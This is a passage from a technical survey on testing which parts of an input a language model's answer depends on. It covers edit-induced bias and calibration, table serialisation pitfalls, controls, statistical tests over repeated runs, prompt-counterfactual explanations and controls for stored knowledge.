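$$\text{bias} = \sum_c P_{\text{edited}}(c)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(c)}{P_{\text{full}}(c)}.$$

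The result is 0 if the proportions stay the same. Suppose a model chooses each of four options 25% of the time on full questions. If it chooses one of them 52% of the time on edited questions and splits the rest evenly, the bias is about 0.17.

Sridhar and colleagues applied this measure to the language model Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of medical exam questions, replacing up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". After they fine-tuned the model on questions edited this way, the bias was still 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other. For XGBoost models on three tabular datasets, retraining reduced the bias to less than 0.01.

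So edited inputs can skew a language model's answers too. But a question with most of its words replaced by "UNKWORDS" is much stranger than the inputs in most removal tests. Deleting one triple from a list of twenty leaves an ordinary list of nineteen. A triple with a blank in it is a less ordinary input. In the kidney example from KGRAG-Ex, the model changed its answer when the text had blanks in it, but not when a whole triple was missing.

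The objection is therefore much stronger against some edits than others. It is also only that an edit's oddity *may* explain a changed answer. To find out whether it does, the tester has to compare the edit with others that are equally odd but leave the relevant facts in place.

### Retraining, and a correction that avoids it

Retraining a model on edited inputs would make such inputs familiar to it, but few users of large models can do this. Sridhar and colleagues point out that retraining is impossible when a provider offers the model only through an API that doesn't allow it. Even for those who have the model's weights, retraining is expensive.

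Retraining also changes what the test explains. A model retrained on incomplete tables may learn to work out a missing price from other columns, which the original model didn't do. Its answers then show what a model can work out from the remaining data, but the user wanted to know why the original model gave a particular answer.

Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which leaves the model alone and corrects its output. If $z$ is the list of raw scores that the model gives to the possible answers, the corrected scores are

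$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected answers on edited inputs match the model's answers on the full inputs as closely as possible. They report that this reduced the bias for images, language and tables, often more than retraining did.

MCal takes little compute, but it aims to make edited inputs give the original answer, while a removal test looks for edits that change it. Because MCal uses only the scores, it cannot restore a lost fact and will mostly undo a general tilt towards one option. It could still hide some real effects, so a tester should report the results with and without it. MCal also needs the raw scores, which some providers don't supply.

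### Side effects in the serialised text

A tester can also introduce errors by editing a table's text carelessly. In CSV, Corin's row is "Corin,45,9". Emptying the price cell gives "Corin,,9", but deleting the number along with its comma gives "Corin,9", which puts the delivery time in the price column. A model could then reasonably treat Corin as the cheapest supplier. This mistake is less likely in JSON, because every value is labeled.

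Deleting a whole row keeps the columns aligned, but other parts of the input may still reflect the deleted row. A caption might mention three suppliers, a total might include Corin's price, or an HTML heading cell might span three rows when only two remain. The deletion then introduces a contradiction as well as removing a fact. A note that Corin is 5 more expensive than Arden would let the model recover the deleted price.

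*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle faulty tables. Without a tool for running code, o4-mini answered 83.0% of questions correctly on clean tables, 49.1% when some cells were empty and 32.1% when some entries contradicted others, such as a taxi ride that ended before it began. The prompt warned the models about such faults, and to answer correctly they had to notice the fault and either repair it or leave out the row, so these drops don't measure confusion alone. But they show that a contradiction left behind by an edit could affect a model's answer more than the missing fact does.

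Deleting a row also moves the later rows up, and position can affect the output, as in the tennis example from RAGE. When Fu and colleagues moved their instructions from before the documents to after them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1%. Two other models also did worse on poems, and all three did worse on number sequences, but the move made little difference for code.

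Changing only the format of a value can also affect a model's answers. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, some cells gave the same value in a different style, such as "22 pounds" instead of "22 lbs". Out of 53 questions, o4-mini's correct answers fell from 44 to 39 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 38 to 30, while GPT-4.1's rose from 9 to 15. Some of this could be variation between runs, but a tester who rewrites a cell should at least keep its units and style.

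Deleting rows also shortens the table, which may itself affect a model's answer. Four models did worse as tables grew from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and they did better on tables with fewer, wider rows at the same total length. Deleting one row from a long table barely changes its length, but removing a random half of the rows changes it a great deal, and a model might then correct its answer simply because the table is shorter.

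### Controls, blanks and combined edits

The most direct remedy is a control, in which the tester deletes something irrelevant of about the same length, in about the same place, and checks whether the answer also changes. The random deletions by Terrenzi and colleagues were a control of this kind. For a table, the tester can use a database query to find rows that do not affect the correct answer.

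A good match is not always available. For example, Arden is in the first row of the supplier table, so no other row matches its position. An alternative is to replace Arden's row with an invented supplier that cannot win, such as one called Dorn that charges 90 and takes 30 days. The table keeps its length and the other rows stay in place. The edit adds a fact, but the correct answer is Corin either way.

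Blanks that are natural to the format make the altered input look less odd. Earlier studies cited by *Auto-Fill* (2026) found that up to 45% of real-world tables have missing cells, so an empty cell should be familiar to most models. For ordinary text, *LEX-EC* (2026) replaces each removed passage with an underscore. Unrelated replacement words could bring their own associations, and plain deletion would put originally separate words side by side.

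But a familiar blank is not necessarily neutral, as o4-mini's results with empty cells show. When working without code, none of the five reasoning models that Gu and colleagues tested did worse with obviously wrong entries such as −1 or 9999 than with empty cells. Similarly, XGBoost's built-in way of handling missing values seemed to make the bias worse on two of Sridhar and colleagues' three tabular datasets.

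Blanking a cell can also fail to remove its information. *Auto-Fill* gives the example of a ranking of university sports teams in which Guelph's rank is missing but must be 3, because every other rank is taken. In a medical table, a reader could work out a missing body mass index from height and weight. An unchanged answer after such an edit is weak evidence that the model didn't use the blanked cell.

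When the parts are pieces of a sentence, the tester can choose removals that leave the sentence grammatical. LLM Analyzer starts by working out which words depend on which. In "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck", removing only "neck" would leave "in" without an object, so the tool keeps "in the neck" together as one segment. It then applies three rules:

- If a segment goes, everything that depends on it goes too.
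- If a segment stays, the dependants it cannot do without stay too.
- If a conjunction such as "and" stays, at least one of the items it joins stays.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on 5,000 sentences from five fields. A grammar checker found no new errors in an average of 97.2% of the edited versions. Their rules also apply to graphs. The tester should remove all of a triple or none of it, because a relation needs both of its entities. Keeping the input grammatical avoids one obvious kind of oddity, though the input may still not resemble the training data.

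Another option is to replace words with fluent alternatives. *LIME-LLM* (2026) compares this with standard LIME, which deletes words. On a dataset of toxic messages, replacing slurs with neutral concepts raised the ROC score (higher is better) from 0.336 to 0.627. On a grammar dataset, the score rose from 0.255 to 0.598. However, a neutral concept is also new information and could influence the answer.

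Every edit has some drawback, so it makes sense to use several and check whether they support the same conclusion, even if they change the answer in different ways. The correct answer is "cannot tell" when Corin's price is blank, Corin when it is 38, and Arden when it is 60. A model that gives all three answers is probably using the price. The oddness of the edited table would be a poor explanation, because 38 and 60 are equally ordinary numbers and lead to different answers.

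### Edits that keep the data consistent

Substituted values cause a further problem if they describe something impossible. Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, address this for programs that classify rows of a table. A denial constraint is a rule stating that certain combinations of values never occur, either in one row or across two. One of their examples concerns homes in New York:

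$$\forall t_1, t_2:\ \neg\,(t_1.\text{Type} = t_2.\text{Type} \,\wedge\, t_1.\text{Beds} > t_2.\text{Beds} \,\wedge\, t_1.\text{Bath} > t_2.\text{Bath} \,\wedge\, t_1.\text{Sqft} < t_2.\text{Sqft}).$$

In words, if two homes are of the same type and one has more bedrooms and more bathrooms, it cannot have less floor space.

Suppose a program predicts that a Manhattan condo with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet is not worth more than $1 million. DiCE, a standard method for generating counterfactuals, suggests that the prediction would change if the condo had 1,750 square feet. But the data includes a condo with two bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,400 square feet, so the larger one-bedroom condo would break the rule. DiCE also suggests a condo with six bedrooms, but a second rule allows at most four in Manhattan.

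Asael and colleagues use DiCE to generate an edit, then look for a nearby row that satisfies all the rules and check whether it still changes the prediction. If it doesn't, they continue the search from that row. On four datasets, between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule, while theirs broke none. On most datasets, their counterfactuals were less than 10% worse than DiCE's on closeness to the original row and about 3% worse on variety.

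The same approach should help with edits to a language model's input. In a table of people with their cities and countries of birth, a rule could require rows with the same city to have the same country. If Ada Renn and another person were both born in Lyon, changing only Ada's country to Belgium would break this rule. A model might then change its answer because the table contradicts itself, or keep it because it relies on the other row.

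Changing her city to Brussels as well would restore consistency, but the tester would then have edited two facts and could not tell which one mattered. Similarly, one of the realistic alternatives in the housing example gives the condo 1,568 square feet and three bathrooms, so it no longer isolates the effect of floor space. The more tightly the rules link the columns, the more often the tester will have to treat several cells as one part.

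The rules can also be too strict. Software can find them automatically in a dataset, but a pattern that holds in the available rows may not hold everywhere. Some Manhattan homes do have five bedrooms, for example, so an edit that breaks such a rule may still be realistic.

Deleting whole rows cannot violate a denial constraint that the full table satisfies, because a deletion creates no new forbidden row or pair of rows. It can break other integrity rules, though. A database may require every order to belong to a customer in another table, so deleting a customer would leave that customer's order without a match. The tester then has to delete the order too, and the test measures the effect of removing both.

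## Measuring a change when outputs vary from run to run

In the kidney question from KGRAG-Ex, the model had to choose one of four options, so it was easy to see whether its answer had changed. Answers in full sentences are harder to compare, because two answers can agree while sharing hardly any words, and a one-word difference can make them contradict each other. The model can also give different answers to the same input on different runs.

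### Four measures and three small changes

Suppose a model reads a patient's record and answers, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested for 6 weeks." After a removal, it might give one of these answers instead:

- a paraphrase: "We suggest targeted radiation therapy for 6 weeks."
- a changed number: "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested for 2 weeks."
- an added "not": "Targeted radiation therapy is not suggested for 6 weeks."

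Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use a similar paraphrase in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* to show that two answers can differ in wording and still make the same recommendation. The table compares how four measures would treat the three answers, assuming each has become more likely than the original.

| New answer | Exact string | Embedding distance | Probability of the original sentence | Classifier: does it recommend radiation? |
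|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase | changed | small | falls | yes, as before |
| changed number | changed | probably small | falls | yes, as before |
| added "not" | changed | possibly small | falls | no |

Comparing exact strings works well for option letters and names, but it treats every paraphrase as a change. Counting the words that differ is no better, because it would score the opposite recommendation as a smaller change than the paraphrase. Adding "not" to the original takes one insertion, while turning it into the paraphrase takes four insertions and deletions.

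An embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a text. If $e(a_0)$ and $e(a_p)$ are the vectors for the answers before and after removing part $p$, the distance between the answers is

$$d = 1 - \cos\bigl(e(a_0), e(a_p)\bigr).$$

*RAG-Ex* (Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) introduced the word-based method that later graph-based methods were compared with. Its software documentation, *explainable lms*, lists an embedding comparison and three comparisons based only on wording, including a count of word edits.

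The main advantage of embeddings is that they handle paraphrases well. But two sentences that differ only by "not" may also have similar vectors, because they share all their other words. *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (2025), a follow-up to RAG-Ex, normalises the similarity scores before turning them into importance weights. If the normalisation stretches the scores to a fixed range, some part will always look important, even when no removal did more than reword the answer.

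The probability of the original answer can show that removing a part had an effect even if the answer stays the same. If removing a row lowers the probability of "Arden" from 0.95 to 0.60, the model will still usually answer "Arden", but the row mattered. This is probably the best measure when the answer is a single word or option letter and the model's provider makes probabilities available. It is less suitable for long answers, because the probability of one exact sentence also falls when the model becomes more likely to word the same answer differently.

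A classifier checks each output for one characteristic, so it ignores differences that the tester doesn't care about. In the example, it would miss the change from 6 weeks to 2 because it only checks whether the answer recommends radiation. A program that extracts the number of weeks would catch it. Any mistakes the classifier makes will look like effects of the removal.

### One run of each input is not enough

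A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature 0 the model picks the most likely token each time, which removes most of the variation, but users often run models at higher settings.

When Balanos and colleagues ran RAG-Ex to compare it with their own method, removing one or two tokens often changed little, while removing whole chunks or paragraphs sometimes had inconsistent effects. Some of this inconsistency could be ordinary variation between runs.

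Suppose a model answers "France" in 70% of runs and "Belgium" in 30%, and that removing a certain triple has no effect on these rates. A tester who runs the model once with the triple and once without it will still get different answers 42% of the time, since 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Ten runs of each input are better but still too few to detect moderate effects. Suppose the answer departs from "France" in 3 of 10 runs on the full graph and in 5 of 10 after the removal. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the 8 departures at least this unevenly between the two groups of runs. Every division except four and four is at least this uneven, and four and four has a probability of about 0.35, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.65. The result is no evidence of an effect, but it doesn't rule one out.

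With 3 departures in 10 runs on the full graph, the tester would need 9 in 10 after the removal to get a p-value below 0.05, since 8 would give about 0.07. If the removal raised the true rate from 30% to 50%, the tester would need about 100 runs of each input for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Testing many parts adds false findings. If a graph has 30 irrelevant triples and the tester checks each at the 5% significance level, an average of 1.5 will appear to matter. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. If the full graph gave 3 departures in ten runs, no removal tested with ten runs could meet this threshold, because even 10 departures out of 10 would give a p-value of about 0.003. If the full graph always gave "France", 8 departures after a removal would be enough.

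Running the full graph and all 30 reduced graphs 100 times each takes 3,100 calls. Trying every part with a few runs and then retesting only the promising parts takes fewer. The retest needs new runs, because some parts will have looked promising by luck.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Fisher's test needs a usual answer to count departures from, and free text often has none. Rauba and colleagues instead compare how similar the answers are to each other. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, works for any change to the input:

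1. Draw $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the original input and $k$ answers $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$ from the changed one.
2. Compute the similarity $s(y_i, y_j)$ of every pair of original answers. Call this collection $P_0$. It shows how much the answers vary without any change to the input.
3. Compute the similarity $s(y_i, y'_j)$ of every original answer to every new one. Call this collection $P_1$.
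4. Measure how far $P_0$ and $P_1$ differ. This is the effect size.
5. Shuffle all $2k$ answers into two random groups of $k$, recompute the effect size, and repeat this $B$ times.

The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with an effect at least as large}}{1 + B}.$$

The similarity is the cosine between embeddings, and the effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum. Shuffling takes no further model calls, so a tester can run many shuffles. With $B$ shuffles, the estimated p-value $\hat{p}$ can't be smaller than $1/(1+B)$, so testing 30 parts at the 0.05 level with a Bonferroni correction requires at least 599 shuffles.

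The method can miss a real change because it never compares the new answers with each other. Suppose the model answers "France" in half its runs on the full graph and "Belgium" in the other half, but always answers "Belgium" after a removal. About half the pairs in $P_0$ match, and so do about half the pairs in $P_1$, so the effect size will be close to 0 even though the removal eliminated "France". Fisher's test on ten runs before the removal and ten after would give a p-value of about 0.03. Including the similarities among the new answers would fix the problem.

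Rauba and colleagues tried their method on a healthcare question by adding a role to the prompt, such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected the four non-medical roles to change the answers and the four medical roles not to. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the 8 tests of medical roles was significant at the 5% level, while 5 of the 8 tests of other roles were. Across seven smaller models, 7 of the 28 tests of medical roles were significant, as were 6 of the 28 tests of other roles. Chance alone would produce about 1.4 significant results in 28 tests, so the smaller models did seem to react to the roles, but not more to the non-medical ones as expected.

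For GPT-4, the effect sizes for the medical roles ranged from 0.20 to 0.25, but none was statistically significant. An effect size of 0.2 can therefore be noise, so a tester should not rank parts by effect size alone.

The choice of embedding also affects the results. In one version of the experiment, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. Rauba and colleagues emphasise that the comedian and child roles had larger effects than the medical ones with every embedding they used. This suggests that a ranking of parts depends less on the embedding than a yes-or-no judgement about one part does. The researchers also tried BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap, but advise against them because small changes in wording strongly affect the scores.

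Long inputs can also make effects harder to detect. With the prompt lengthened to 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect. The effect of removing one row from a long table may be just as hard to detect.

Another of their experiments used patient records with labelled fields such as age, cholesterol and smoking status. Some edits, such as changing the patient's name, should not have affected the advice on heart disease, while others, such as changing cholesterol or diabetes status, should have. They could therefore measure how often a model's answers changed when they should have, and how often when they shouldn't. Phi-3 did best when they allowed 1% false alarms, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%. A tester can measure a test's false alarm rate in the same way by removing irrelevant rows from a table.

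### What the model might have answered

Suppose a model is given the full graph and answers "France". Running it again with one triple removed does not show what it would have answered in the first run if that triple had been missing, because the new run uses different random draws.

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the new run is all the tester needs. Let $x$ be the actual prompt, $y$ the actual output and $x^*$ a different prompt. The probability that the output would have been $y^*$ is

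$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y = y, X = x, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of getting $y^*$ from the new prompt, and it doesn't depend on the actual output $y$. Beckers calls this the simple semantics and proves that it follows from treating each token as a truly random draw. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so what the model drew after one prompt gives no information about what it would have drawn after another.

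Computers use pseudo-random numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value such as the time. Taken literally, this means the counterfactual answer could depend on when the model was run. Beckers considers this dependence irrelevant to what people want to know about a model.

Two earlier methods, by Chatzi and colleagues and by Ravfogel and colleagues, instead use a sampling technique called Gumbel-max, which reuses the random draws from the original run. This favours answers close to the original one. Suppose the model answers "France" 70% of the time and "Belgium" 30% of the time with the full graph, and gives each answer 50% of the time with the reduced graph. If it answered "France" in the original run, the chance that it would have answered "Belgium" with the reduced graph is 50% under the simple semantics. With Gumbel-max the chance is 29%, because only 20 of the 70 percentage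 points for "France" shift to "Belgium".

Beckers objects that a bias towards the original answer is unhelpful for counterfactual explanations, which are meant to identify changes that lead to a clearly different output. In this example, the bias would make the triple look less influential in that run. Across many runs, though, both methods give "Belgium" half the time after the removal, so a tester who compares overall rates doesn't have to choose between them. Reusing the draws can also reduce noise, and Beckers accepts that it is useful for comparing models efficiently. But it requires control of the sampling process, which the most popular commercial models don't offer, whereas any user can run a model again.

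Under the simple semantics, if removing a triple leaves the rates at 70% and 30%, the model would still have had a 30% chance of answering "Belgium" without it. A chance of a different answer is therefore not evidence that the triple mattered. Beckers suggests that a changed prompt can explain an output if it makes a distant output likely enough. A tester also has to check how often the original prompt gives such an output.

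### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals and colleagues base their explanations on scores over many runs. They list four difficulties in applying counterfactual explanations to generated text, and deal with them as follows:

1. A generated text is not a single decision. They add a classifier that rates each output for one characteristic, and explain the rating.
2. Most counterfactual methods ignore the order of the input, but language depends on it. They let the user choose which units to remove, such as words, sentences or whole documents.
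3. The explanations depend on how the method searches and what it puts in place of a removed unit. They mostly use underscores but allow other choices.
4. The same prompt can give different outputs. They run it several times and combine the ratings into one score.

If $f$ is the score, $S$ the prompt and $t$ a threshold, an explanation is a minimal set of units $E$ for which $f(S) > t$ but $f(S \setminus E) < t$. The user has to choose the score and the threshold. In the dog story example, the word "horrible" is an explanation if the user cares about the average sentiment. It may not be one if the user wants almost no very negative stories, because GPT-2 still wrote some after the word was removed.

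The search algorithm, PCE-1, works like this:

1. Run the full prompt several times and compute the score. Stop if it is not above the threshold.
2. Mask each unit alone and compute the score again.
3. Report every unit that brings the score below the threshold by itself.
4. Combine the remaining units into sets and test the smallest sets first. Among sets of equal size, start with those whose units had the lowest scores when masked alone. When a set works, skip all larger sets that contain it.
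5. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

Goethals and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters). The last two columns give the averages for Llama and OLMo, in that order.

| Characteristic | Units | Runs | Threshold | Explanations per prompt | Units per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right-leaning news story | words | 10 | 5 of 10 | 3.06, 4.77 | 1.12, 1.04 |
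| toxic text | words | 100 | 5 of 100 | 5.00, 4.43 | 1.08, 1.15 |
| negative sentiment | sentences | 10 | average of 0 | 2.47, 2.40 | 2.16, 2.22 |

The models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story as politically left, centre or right. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", Llama and OLMo each wrote right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" reduced this to 3 of 10 for Llama. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to 0 of 10, and masking "to" reduced it to 1.

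PCE-1 doesn't test whether such differences could be due to chance. The fall from 8 to 3 has a p-value of about 0.07. If a headline gives right-leaning stories 60% of the time and masking has no effect, each masked version still has a 17% chance of scoring below 5 out of 10. A ten-word headline would then produce 1.7 false explanations on average.

The OLMo results are probably too strong to be due to chance, but "to" is an odd word to find among the explanations. OLMo had nearly five explanations per headline, close to the limit of five, and almost all were single words. Perhaps any gap in the headline makes OLMo write a different kind of story. Masking words that should not matter would help show whether the gap itself has an effect.

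Better evidence comes from headlines that Goethals and colleagues had not yet used. They took the 20 words most often responsible for right-leaning stories, relative to how often the words occurred, and chose the 100 new headlines that contained the most of them. OLMo's stories were right-leaning 49.8% of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3% for 100 random ones (p = 0.008). Headlines about politicians and lawsuits may lead to more partisan stories whatever words they use, so the topics may explain part of this difference. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", reduced the rate to 31.4%, which is more convincing evidence because the topics stayed the same.

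The models continued prompts from a dataset known to provoke toxic text. OLMo's continuations were toxic only 0.6% of the time, so Goethals and colleagues ran each prompt 100 times and studied the prompts with the highest rates. A sentence about Steve Bannon and the Confederate flag led to toxic text in 9 of 100 runs for Llama and 6 for OLMo. Masking the word "call" reduced these counts to 1 and 0. OLMo's original count was barely above the threshold of 5, and a prompt with a true rate of 6% would fall below that threshold about 28% of the time even with nothing masked.

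They then had another model write new prompts around five random words. With words from the explanations, 3.0% of OLMo's outputs were toxic, compared with 2.3% for words from the most toxic prompts in general. They suggest that explanations could help people looking for weaknesses in a model. Both rates are well above 0.6%. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance, because the standard deviations were 15.7 and 13.6 percentage points over 100 samples each.

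**Sentiment.** The models continued long story prompts, and the score measured negative sentiment. One prompt, which argued about the right to own a dog, scored 0.96 for Llama. Masking two sentences that called coercion and interference with dog ownership immoral lowered the score to 0. These explanations averaged about two sentences, while most explanations in the other cases were single words. Long prompts often repeat a point, so it may remain after one sentence is removed.

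Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations reduced OLMo's average score from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31, so most of the improvement seems to come from paraphrasing in general, although in 31.6% of cases the random choice was also in the explanation. Goethals and colleagues suggest that the model that wrote the paraphrases may have made them more positive.

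### Masks trained without the language model

Repeated runs take a lot of compute, so some methods search for influential parts without using the model. One is CFFTLLMExplainer, by Wang and colleagues, which compares the texts of the full and reduced graphs. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on BioToolKG, a knowledge graph of bioinformatics tools, databases and file types, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They wanted to know which parts of an input graph the model depended on.

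Training adjusts the node masks $m_v$ and edge masks $m_e$, where 0 means removed and 1 means kept, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{semantic}} + \text{four further terms}.$$

The further terms push the masks towards 0 or 1, preserve a minimum number of edges, protect certain parts and discourage separating linked nodes. The two main terms are

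$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}} = \lambda_V \sum_{v} \lambda_v m_v + \lambda_E \sum_{e} \lambda_{\psi(e)} m_e,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{semantic}} = 1 - \cos\bigl(\text{TF-IDF}(\mathcal{T}(G)),\ \text{TF-IDF}(\mathcal{T}(G'))\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(G)$ is the text of the full graph, $\mathcal{T}(G')$ is the text of the reduced graph, and the $\lambda$ values are weights. TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts, giving more weight to rarer words. Wang and colleagues chose it because pretrained embeddings were not sensitive enough to differences between sequences of tools.

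The stated goal is a large change in meaning from a small removal, but both signs in the printed formula are reversed for that goal. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$ grows with the masks, so it penalises keeping parts rather than removing them. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{semantic}}$ grows as the texts become less alike, so adding it to a loss that training minimises favours keeping them alike. With the reported settings, keeping an edge of the main types adds 2 to the loss, while a text distance of just 0.05 adds 20, so minimising the loss would tend to preserve the text.

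The training probably used a different formula, because the paper reports that the semantic term rose while the graph became sparser. This would happen if the code subtracted the semantic term. But if the code also penalised keeping parts, both main terms would favour removal, and only the remaining terms would limit it. A loss that matched the stated goal would penalise the parts removed, $1 - m$, and subtract the semantic term.

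Even with the signs corrected, the search would not depend on the model's output. But Wang and colleagues ran the model on the reduced graph afterwards, so their experiment tests the result by removal.

The test covered one pipeline, a sequence of tools for reconstructing RNA transcripts from sequencing data. Given the full graph, the fine-tuned model listed Hisat2, Samtools, Scallop and Gffcompare. Given the reduced graph, it listed Ballgown, Cufflinks, Ensembl, Hisat2, IGV, StringTie and VEP. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. These lists share only Hisat2 out of ten distinct items, so their similarity is 0.10.

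Part of this drop is unsurprising because the removed nodes included Samtools, Scallop and Gffcompare, the tools that disappeared from the answer. A model that mostly copied tool names from its input would behave the same way.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also removed matching numbers of random nodes and edges, and the nodes that received the most attention in the model. The similarities for the random removals can be derived from the tools they list for the fine-tuned model.

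| Removal | Similarity to the original list |
|---|---|
| learned masks | 0.10 |
| nodes with the most attention | 0.14 |
| random nodes, edges or both (eight versions) | 0.20 to 0.75 |

The learned masks changed the list the most, and Wang and colleagues take this as support for their method. However, the attention-based removal also left only Hisat2 from the original list. Its list is more similar to the original only because the model named three new tools instead of six. One random removal of edges gave a similarity of 0.20, so the gap between learned and random masks isn't always large either.

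The paper lists one answer for each condition, so these comparisons have the same problem as a single run on the Ada Renn graph. They show that the fine-tuned model's list changed when it received this reduced graph, but not that the learned masks find influential parts better than attention does. Testing that would require more pipelines and repeated runs, including some on the full graph to measure how much the list varies when nothing is missing.

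## Separating use of the input from the model's stored knowledge

Repeated runs can show that removing a triple made no difference to a model's answers, but not why. Suppose the graph describes Victor Hugo instead of Ada Renn:

1. (Victor Hugo, born in, Besançon)
2. (Besançon, located in, France)
3. (Victor Hugo, country of birth, France)

If a tester asks for Hugo's country of birth, most models will answer "France" whichever triples they receive, even with no graph, because they learned the fact in training. No removal changes the answer, so there is no counterfactual set. A model that read every triple would give the same answers, so this result doesn't show that the model ignores the graph.

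### What an unchanged answer can mean

Suppose removing triple 3 leaves the answer at "France". There are three possible explanations:

- The model ignored triple 3 and answered from stored knowledge both times.
- The model read triple 3 but didn't need it, because the other triples or its stored knowledge already supplied the answer.
- The model took its answer from triple 3 in the first run, and stored knowledge filled the gap in the second.

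If someone later corrects an error in the data, a model that takes its answer from the triple would probably change its answer to match, while a model that ignores the triple would keep giving the old one.

Stored knowledge can also replace one triple in a chain. The earlier analysis of the Ada Renn graph assumed that the model needs either triple 3 or both triple 1 and triple 2. But a real model has probably stored the fact that Lyon is in France, which is what triple 2 states, so triple 1, which gives her birthplace as Lyon, would be enough by itself. The minimal sufficient sets would then be {1} and {3}, and the only minimal counterfactual set would be {1, 3}. The Shapley values would change from 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Triple 2 would drop out of every explanation, even if the model uses it whenever it is in the input.

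### Asking the question with no input

The simplest control is to remove the whole input and ask only the question. If the answer stays the same, the model can produce it without the input, so an unchanged answer after a smaller removal gives almost no information about the removed part. The control doesn't show that the model relied on stored knowledge when it had the input.

The test can also miss stored knowledge that only helps in combination with the input. Without the graph, no model can identify Ada Renn's birthplace, but once the graph gives it as Lyon, the model may fill in the country from stored knowledge. To catch this, the tester has to ask about each link separately or invent the city as well as the person.

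Deng, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Temporal Understanding in LLMs for Semi-structured Tables*, ran several such controls on questions about Wikipedia infoboxes. One question asks how many years the pitcher Al McBean played for the Pittsburgh Pirates. They compared a plain prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, a prompt that added worked examples, and their own C.L.E.A.R. prompt, which tells the model to find the relevant rows and cite evidence from them. These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-4o, by now an old model:

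| Input | Plain prompt | Worked examples | C.L.E.A.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| full table | 75.80 | 82.69 | 85.08 |
| no table | 75.91 | 73.31 | 69.44 |
| table with the entity renamed | 74.94 | 76.36 | 82.62 |
| relevant rows deleted | 69.71 | 70.89 | 62.82 |
| relevant rows deleted, with a warning | 6.89 | 8.34 | 7.30 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o scored about 76% both with the table and without it. Deleting only the relevant rows lowered the score by 6 points, but this test could not have revealed much about whether the rows mattered, because GPT-4o scored just as well with no table. GPT-4o may still have used the table when it was present. It may have got different questions right each time, and with the other two prompts the table raised its score by 9 and 16 points.

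The warning in the last row told the model that the information might be missing. Adding it to the plain prompt raised the rate at which GPT-4o reported the gap from 19.45% to 89.89%. The instructions therefore largely determined whether the model filled the gap from stored knowledge. However, Deng and colleagues tried the warning only on tables with rows deleted. Some of this change could come from the model declining to answer more often once warned, even when the rows are there.

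The no-table score also depends on the prompt. Without the table, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 54.69% with the plain prompt, 42.85% with worked examples and 31.81% with the C.L.E.A.R. prompt. Deng and colleagues credit C.L.E.A.R. with reducing memorisation, but the model's stored knowledge was the same each time. The control measures how readily a model answers from memory as well as what it has stored, and a prompt about finding rows may make it less likely to answer when there are none. Some correct answers may also be guesses.

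Deleting only the relevant rows can affect a model's score differently from removing the whole table. With the plain prompt, PaLM 2 scored 66.63% with no table and 78.40% with the relevant rows deleted, higher than its 69.75% with the full table. Three of the other five models showed the same pattern. The remaining rows may have helped the models recall the deleted ones. But with worked examples, all six models did worse with the partial table than with none, so the effect isn't dependable.

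Guessing is easier to allow for when the number of options is fixed. Pang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables*, removed the whole table from 500 questions with two options each. On questions about Wikipedia tables, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% with the table and 55.4% without it. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

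$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad k = 2s - 1.$$

By this estimate, the model could work out 40% of the answers with the table and 10.8% without it. The comparison is approximate, because the score with the table matches the one for the full test set, not just the 500 questions. The 10.8% may not all come from stored knowledge either, since language models wrote most of the wrong options and the model could recognize those by their wording.

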